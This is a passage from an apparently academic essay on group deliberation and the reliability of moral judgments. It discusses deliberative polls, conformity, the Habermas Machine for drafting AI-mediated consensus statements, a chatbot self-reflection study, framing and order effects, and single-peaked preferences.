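So conformity within the small groups was weak. If the spread was as likely to rise as to fall without conformity, and conformity always makes it fall, then conformity in about 19% of the pairings would be enough to raise the share in which the spread fell from 50% to 59.5%. Regression to the mean could also be hiding a little polarization.

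Luskin and colleagues also take the results as a sign that participants were weighing the merits, which is harder to accept. A slanted briefing or a persuasive expert on the panel would push every group the same way, without making any group more uniform or more extreme than the others, so neither would show up in the three measures. The results rule out only pressure inside the small group.

A group's average and spread can miss changes that cancel out. If a man at 0.2 and a woman at 0.8 persuade each other completely and swap positions, both measures stay the same. Goyal and colleagues likewise warn that standard measures of polarization may miss how deliberation reorganizes people's views.

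### Who speaks and who gives way

The domination result is the most surprising of the three because a large literature gives reason to expect the opposite. Luskin and colleagues cite the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg for the expectation that some participants, often the socially disadvantaged, speak less assertively or get less attention. They also note that there is generally little systematic evidence on the effects of particular features of a discussion, and name an experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) as a notable exception.

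The two bodies of work measure different things, so both can be right. *D* records where attitudes ended up. If the men in a group talk for 80% of the time and the women, unpersuaded, write down the same answers as before, *D* is close to zero although half of the group barely spoke. A measure of attitude change can't detect it, because the silence changes nobody's private attitude. The harm is that the men never heard the women's arguments. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that *D* does not measure inequality in the conversation. For that they cite research by Alice Siu, who found in 2009 that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke about the same number of words and for about as long. This is reassuring about deliberative polls, where moderators draw out quiet members, but it is weak evidence about a town meeting or a staff room.

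Even as a measure of attitudes, *D* depends heavily on who is in the group. Suppose 20% of a group's members are disadvantaged. They move 0.4 toward the advantaged members' position, and the advantaged members move 0.2 toward theirs. The disadvantaged have moved twice as far, but the advantaged have more members, so the group's average moves away from the advantaged members' position. *D* is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, which counts as a win for the disadvantaged. Giving the two sides equal weight yields +0.1, a win for the advantaged. Luskin and colleagues defend weighting by size on the ground that what matters in a democracy is the position of the whole group. Equal weighting is better suited to finding out whose endorsements held up in discussion with the other side.

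They also report that the two sides moved toward each other, with the advantaged side moving slightly further. This deserves little weight, because regression to the mean would shrink the gap between two small subgroups even if they had never met.

### A machine that drafts the common ground

Deliberative polls avoid consensus on purpose. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024, aims at it. The system, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses language models to write a statement that a divided group can support. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, several of whom built it, explain how it works:

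1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts a number of candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express the group's common ground.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's written opinion, how she would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
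4. The members rank the best candidates themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members choose between the old version and the new one.

Group members never talk to each other, and one question takes about 15 minutes. More than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, a clear but modest advantage. Groups were also less divided on the issue afterwards.

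This narrowing is hard to explain because a statement of common ground gives its readers reasons and also tells them what the group supposedly agrees on. The second part resembles Bostyn and Roets's percentages in a more polished form. Tessler and colleagues do mention a finding that counts against pure conformity. In a representative UK sample, separate groups shifted in the same direction on certain topics. Groups that only followed their own majorities would have shifted in different directions wherever those majorities differed. The common direction suggests a shared influence, which could be the better argument or a leaning in the model that wrote every statement. Giving some groups a plain list of the members' reasons, with no claim about what they have in common, would show whether the claim of agreement contributes to the narrowing.

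When the machine drafted statements from the opinions alone, it weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, it tended to give minority views too much weight. This keeps dissenting views from being erased, but it also makes the final statement a poor guide to what the group thinks and gives anyone who wants influence a reason to write a sharp critique.

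Whether such a system favours bland statements depends on how it combines people's preferences. Suppose five people consider two statements about the voting age. One says to lower it after introducing civics lessons, and three people would rate it 7 out of 7 while two would rate it 1. The other says that young people deserve a hearing and any change needs care, and all five would rate it 5. The bland statement has the higher average, 5 against 4.6, and the higher lowest rating, but the specific one wins a ranked vote by three to two. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so it has some protection against bland statements. DeepMind researchers tried several other rules in a predecessor, including one based only on the most dissatisfied member, and the bland statement would win under that rule.

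Zaghouani summarises three critics of optimizing for agreement. Volpe argues that it may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never thought a discussion should be steered toward consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimize, the training data and the method of counting each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The voting-age example supports this, since the same five opinions give opposite results. Oleart and Palomo Hernández object that such systems take the politics out of political disagreement. All three worry that people will endorse a text while the underlying conflict of values remains unchanged.

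For testing endorsements, that worry seems right. Accepting a group statement shows only that a person can live with its wording, as Keshmirian's participants could live with their group's rating. Only a private question about the value would show whether she now holds it. Zaghouani proposes some repairs but doesn't test them on people. Every statement would include a line that names the unresolved conflict. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them and veto the result. To find out who influenced a clause, the system would rewrite it without a given person's contribution and compare the two versions.

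### Reflecting before the discussion

People who join a discussion with a half-formed view have little basis for resisting a confident majority, so it might help to have them think first. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, tested this with 1,173 Americans. Everyone read a neutral page about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They gave their opinion on a seven-point scale, then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think, and that had instructions not to push them toward any view. Others answered similar questions in writing by themselves, and the rest watched an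 unrelated video. All participants then gave their opinion again, discussed the policy by anonymous text chat in groups of three, and gave their opinion a final time.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 128 | 132 | 131 |
| People who changed their rating during the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| People who changed between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
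| Average total change, from first answer to last | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme members during discussion | 0.56 points | 0.45 points | 0.37 points |

More than a sixth of the people who watched the video changed their rating after seven minutes, even though they had heard nothing about the policy in that time. Subtracting this noise from the 30% who changed after talking to the chatbot leaves perhaps 13 percentage points due to the conversation.

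Groups had better discussions after using the chatbot. About 62% of them scored above the median video group on an index of how much people gave reasons, respected counterarguments and looked for agreement. Writing alone made no detectable difference to the index, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The same language model, Gemma, played the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to people who wrote in a style they had picked up from it seven minutes earlier. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

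Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasoning than either other group. Afterwards, the three groups gave similar answers to most questions. The chatbot group still felt better prepared and more empathetic toward opponents than those who had written alone, and those who had written alone still rated their own understanding of the policy below the video group's. Li and colleagues suspect that the chatbot gave people some of the effects of discussion early. The timing of the changes fits this. The chatbot group changed more before the discussion and less during it (0.55 points, against 0.70 for the video group), and all three groups changed by about the same amount in total.

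The effect on conformity is harder to interpret. Groups that had used the chatbot moved less during the discussion but still ended up closer together than the others. Their members could have understood each other better and found real common ground, or seven minutes of imagining the other side could have made them more willing to give way to it. Li and colleagues report that the gap narrowed in every condition, but not whether the narrowing differed significantly between conditions. Participants gave their final answers within the same half-hour session, so the study doesn't show whether the convergence would have lasted a month.

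### What makes conformity more or less likely

The clearest evidence is that people conform more when they see a majority's answers before settling on their own. The experiments on this assigned people at random, and even invented percentages changed their answers. Requiring a joint answer probably also increases conformity, but the evidence is less direct. Keshmirian's groups had to agree, and they produced ratings that their members did not hold. Deliberative polls require no joint answer and show little homogenization. But the two also differ in length, topic, briefing and moderation, any of which might explain the contrast.

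Luskin and colleagues credit the polls' results to three features of the design. Participants decide only what they individually think. Moderators discourage them from announcing a verdict, such as "I prefer Policy X", and encourage them to say what the policy would lead to and whether that would be good. Organisers randomly select participants and randomly assign them to groups, so most groups contain some disagreement. The second feature seems the easiest to copy and the most neglected. In an ordinary meeting, the chair asks each person in turn where they stand, which is close to Asch's procedure, and asks for reasons afterwards.

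As Luskin and colleagues point out, nobody has yet varied these features one at a time on a large scale. An organiser with 80 groups could run the discussions in an afternoon. All the groups would get the same briefing. Half would have to agree on an answer, and half of the groups in each condition would start with a show of hands. Asking participants for private answers at the end and again after a month would show which feature makes people say things they don't believe.

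Some conformity is reasonable, so the aim shouldn't be to eliminate it. If one of eight people discussing a story about a dying parent has worked in a hospice for twenty years, the other seven have good reason to give her verdict weight even when she can't put all of her reasons into words. They can't do that if every verdict stays hidden. It is better for the organiser to withhold the verdicts until people have finished talking and privately written down their answers, then show them how the group voted and ask again. Since they have heard no new reasons, any further change is due to the vote count alone, apart from noise. The organiser can report both answers.

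## Whether reflected judgments are better by independent checks

An organiser who records each person's answers before the discussion, after it and after the vote count still has to decide which to trust. Asking people which answer is better would only add another endorsement. She needs a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone endorses, and the most obvious one is accuracy on questions with a correct answer.

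### Estimates that someone can mark

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. They first wrote down estimates for eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again, alone.

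On the questions people had discussed in groups, their second answers had 31% less error than their first. The average of four groups' agreed answers, from 20 people in all, had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. On the four questions people had not discussed, averaging their second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%, which fits the evidence that one person's second guess adds little.

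The experiment had thousands of participants but only a few questions. Every group discussed the same four, so the discussed and undiscussed questions also differed in content, and the discussed ones may have been easier to work out together. A laboratory follow-up with 100 students used the same questions, so it can't rule this out. The groups do seem to have reasoned, though, because their agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by any of seven mechanical ways of combining the members' first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident person.

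Members' answers became more alike within each group, and the groups' averages moved further apart, which Navajas and colleagues compare to group polarization. Both changes came with better answers, though either might seem like a reason to distrust a discussion about values. The differences between groups helped because the errors of separate groups partly cancel. The average of five second answers from five different groups was more accurate than the average of all the first answers in the auditorium. This gives some reason to collect endorsements after discussion in many small, separate groups rather than one large one.

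With questions of fact, a researcher can also measure how often right and wrong answers each survive a discussion, which she can't do for values. If people kept 90% of their right answers and 60% of their wrong ones, the likelihood ratio for a surviving answer would be 1.5. There are several reasons to doubt that the same discussion would sort values equally well. Someone who remembers how many steps the tower has can persuade the others because they agree on what makes an estimate good, but people who disagree about whether to tell a dying man the truth may not agree on what makes an answer good. Unlike an estimate of the tower's height, an answer about values may also affect someone's standing in their church. And averaging would not remove a prejudice that the whole auditorium shares. Navajas and colleagues limit their claim to questions of general knowledge, where it is easy to judge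 whether an answer is correct.

Politically charged facts are a little closer to values. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews research on group accuracy, including a 2019 study in which crowds stayed accurate despite their members' political biases, and social influence made them more accurate and less polarized.

Pooling arguments made the majority firmer in the phone example, but it can also let a minority with the weaker case win. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of a jury whose members each know some of the evidence. Suppose there are ten equally weighty facts, six for option A and four for option B, and each of many jurors knows three at random. At first two-thirds of the jurors favour A. The minority then tells everyone the facts it knows for B. Every juror now knows all four facts for B and at most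 three for A, so they all vote for B. The discussion then stops because nobody is left to argue for A.

If each juror had started with five facts, a few would have had five facts favoring A and held out. They would have shared the rest of the case for A, and the jury would have returned to A, the better option. Real jurors don't count facts like this, but the example shows that unanimity proves little when only one side has had to give its reasons.

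### Answers that depend on wording and order

Researchers can catch some errors in value judgments even without a list of correct answers to check them against. If a person's verdict depends on which of two stories she read first, something other than the merits has influenced it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone diverts the runaway vehicle with a switch, and in the other, he pushes a person into its path or drops them there through a trapdoor. Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving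 all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die.

| Judgment | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Rated pushing and switching equally bad | 24% (switch first) | 45% (push first) |
| Rated dropping and switching equally bad | 46% (switch first) | 70% (drop first) |
| Ethics specialists who rated their two cases equally bad | 26% (switch first) | 56% (push or drop first) |
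| Philosophers who chose the risky programme | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Other academics who chose the risky programme | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

Half of the participants were asked to reflect by thinking of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case, and they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others (a median of 98 seconds against 49 on the first trolley case), and 39% of them rated the two trolley cases equally bad, compared with 54% of the others. But the order and wording of the cases, which should not matter, affected their answers just as much as the others'.

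The order effects were also no smaller among the 40% of philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem before the experiment. Nobody had tested whether those opinions were stable, but the result suggests that even long-held views can be influenced by accidental factors.

One defence of the participants is that "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second disaster people read about, but its effect there was much weaker. A better defence is that a minute or two with a web questionnaire is very little reflection. And in the trolley cases, someone who has just condemned pushing may rate the switch more harshly because she wants to treat similar cases alike, which is a respectable motive even though she saw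 the pushing case first only by chance.

Judgments about general principles were somewhat more stable. The order of the cases made no clear difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Of the philosophers, 59% endorsed it when the switch case came first, and 62% when it came second. An earlier study by the same researchers had found a difference, so the evidence is mixed.

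Effects this large are probably unusual. McDonald et al (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether positive or negative wording changes moral judgments. The average shift was half a standard deviation, but only 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for journals' preference for publishing positive results. With a shift of 0.22, a random person who read the more favourable wording would judge more favourably than a random person who read the other wording about 56% of the time.

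Those averages come from experiments in which different people read each wording, so they don't show how many individuals would change their answers. If 60% of one group approve of an act and 40% of the other do, anywhere between 20% and 100% of people might answer differently under the two wordings. For this reason Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, gave the same people both versions for four types of framing effect. They conclude that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Such a study also needs a group that reads the same wording twice, because many people would change their answers even if the wording stayed the same. Even without a within-person test, the table shows that of the 79 in every hundred philosophers who chose the risky programme under the "die" wording, at most 32 would also have chosen it under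 the "saved" wording. The other 47 or more chose it because of the wording or by chance.

### Seeing two cases side by side

One remedy is to show people the cases they have judged inconsistently and let them reconsider. *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference abstract, reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then judged them all again. In the first round, people rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs. Each person's inconsistency score is the sum of the rating differences across their five pairs, from 0 to 25.

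| Second round | Score before | Score after | Inconsistent pairs that ended up with equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases one at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 | 38% |
| Cases side by side | 5.10 | 2.98 | 52% |
| Side by side, after a prompt to check one's own consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 51% |

The last column overstates the improvement, because some pairs that differ by chance in one round will match by chance in the next. The fall in the average score is better evidence of improvement, since it covers every pair, not just those that were inconsistent at first. Simply answering again made people more consistent, and seeing the cases together helped more. The prompt added no clear benefit. Many people left an inconsistency unresolved even after recognising it, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did with their choices between gambles.

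Whether consistent answers are more likely to be right depends on how they became consistent. Suppose a person judges two cases that deserve the same answer, and each judgment has a 60% chance of being right. If her errors are independent, both judgments are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and they conflict 48% of the time. When her answers match without any help, they are therefore right 69% of the time (36 out of 52), and a match is 1.5 times as likely when a given answer is right as when it is wrong.

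Suppose a researcher now shows her the two cases whenever her answers conflict, and she makes them match by giving up one answer at random. Half of the conflicts end with two right answers and half with two wrong ones, so all her answers are now consistent, but still 60% of them are right. Making people consistent improves their judgments only if they tend to give up the worse of two conflicting judgments. Assuming independent errors is also generous, because a prejudice will usually produce the same wrong answer in both cases, which pushes the likelihood ratio of a match toward 1.

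People seem to resolve conflicts between their moral judgments in opposite directions. Barak Corren and colleagues (2016) found that people who consider the switch and footbridge trolley cases together stop judging them differently, but some accept both acts and others reject both. Each view is consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Presenting cases together can also reverse people's judgments. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 people, that compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who rated the acts separately thought direct killing was worse, but when people rated them side by side, they thought indirect killing was worse. One likely reason is that the number of lives saved is hard to judge by itself but easy to compare with another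 number, so the comparison draws attention away from how the person dies.

The form of the question mattered too. Direct killing came out ahead more often in matching tasks, where people typically fill in the figure that would make two options equally good, than when people chose between the acts or rated them. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found similar reversals with 500 people. Participants gave more priority to a treatment's effectiveness, relative to patients' quality of life, when they filled in figures than when they chose or rated. They also gave effectiveness more priority when they saw the treatments together than one at a time.

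This makes it hard to say which format reveals what people value. A side-by-side comparison makes inconsistencies easier to notice, but a doctor or a parent usually meets one case at a time, and the features that stand out in a comparison may not matter most in that case. Asking whether one value is wiser than another is also a side-by-side comparison. A researcher could ask about the values both together and separately, and give more weight to a verdict that comes out the same. This would filter out answers that the format produced, but it would not catch a fixed prejudice.

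### Preferences that a majority can act on

Another check applies to a whole group. Suppose a town with three equal groups of residents is deciding what to do with its airport.

| Third of residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | End flights | Keep as is | Expand |
| Centre | Keep as is | Expand | End flights |
| South | Expand | End flights | Keep as is |

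Two-thirds of the town would rather end flights than keep the airport as it is, two-thirds would rather keep it than expand it, and two-thirds would rather expand it than end flights. Every option loses to another, so the order of the votes decides the outcome. If the chair first holds a vote between keeping and expanding, keeping wins and then loses to ending flights. If she first holds a vote between ending flights and keeping, ending flights wins and then loses to expanding. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it could also arise among the links of a moral graph, since those links come from majority votes on pairs of values.

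The three options form a natural line, from no flights through the present number to more. A person's ranking is single-peaked on that line if she has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The rankings in the North and Centre are single-peaked, but the ranking in the South is not, because people there put keeping the airport last although it is next to their favourite. They might think a half-used airport has the drawbacks of both other options. If a discussion persuaded them that it is still better than no airport, everyone's ranking would be single-peaked, and keeping the airport would beat each rival by two to one. Nobody's first choice would have changed, and the winner would be the favourite of the person in the middle of the line.

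List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation moves real preferences in this direction. They used nine deliberative polls in which participants had ranked three or more options on a total of 13 issues. For each issue they calculated

$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of participants and *m* is the largest number whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same line. *S* is 1 when everyone's ranking fits. When nobody is indifferent between options, it can't fall below 2/3 with three options or 1/3 with four, so some fit is inevitable.

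*S* rose by 0.10 on average. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether the towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. The average did not change on the three issues that the public had already discussed a great deal (the British monarchy, an Australian republic and New Haven's airport), but it rose by 0.13 on the other ten. *S* also rose more among participants who knew more at the end of the event (0.15, against 0.05 for the rest), which suggests that people weren't just copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

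After deliberation, people mostly agreed more about what the choice was but still disagreed about the answer, since their first choices became more alike on only four of the 13 issues. The option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote changed on eight issues, so deliberation did not simply confirm what the majority had wanted.

The New Haven poll had a good check on what caused the increase, because half of its participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. In each half, the increase on revenue sharing came largely or entirely around the time people discussed it, so reading at home or answering the survey twice probably did not cause it. The narrow range of subjects is a weakness, since nine of the 13 issues concern electricity in Texas.

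Much of the order could also come from the briefing. If a booklet presents energy policy as a trade-off between cost and pollution, readers will learn to line up coal, gas and wind in that way. *S* will rise even if the booklet leaves out something they would have cared about, such as who has to live next to the power station. A shared line is useful for reaching a decision, but it may reflect the choices of whoever wrote the briefing.

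*S* describes a group, so it can't supply a likelihood ratio for one person's endorsement. It bears on whether "what the majority prefers" has a definite meaning, but a majority can have a definite preference that is bad. For example, a school board in 1900 might be choosing between caning pupils for any offence, for serious offences only, or never. Every member's ranking could be single-peaked, and the board could settle on caning for serious offences without a voting paradox.

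### Rating how a person reasons

A researcher can also judge people's reasoning rather than their answers. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues assess what they call wise reasoning from how people think about a conflict, such as a quarrel between friends. Signs of it include admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's points of view, recognising that circumstances may change, and looking for a compromise. These resemble the qualities that Rawls required of a competent judge in 1951, and neither set depends on which answer the person gives.

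Self-distancing, in which a person thinks about her own problem as an outsider would, is meant to encourage this kind of reasoning. A higher rating afterward might reflect the instructions rather than better reasoning, because someone who has just been told to take an outsider's view will naturally mention more points of view, and the rating counts them. The improvement would be more convincing if it also appeared weeks later, on a different conflict and without the instructions.

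If 70% of the people who endorse the wiser of two values reason well by this measure, and 50% of those who endorse the other do, then a person's good reasoning favours their value by a likelihood ratio of 1.4. But, as with survival rates, nobody can estimate those percentages without first knowing which value is wiser. As a partial substitute, a researcher could use questions of fact to check whether people with high ratings also make better forecasts or estimates.

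The rating may also favour moderate answers, because looking for a compromise counts as a sign of wisdom. That is sensible in a quarrel over a holiday or a shared fence. But in 1840 an abolitionist who refused to compromise with slaveholders would have scored lower than someone who considered both sides and proposed a more humane form of slavery.
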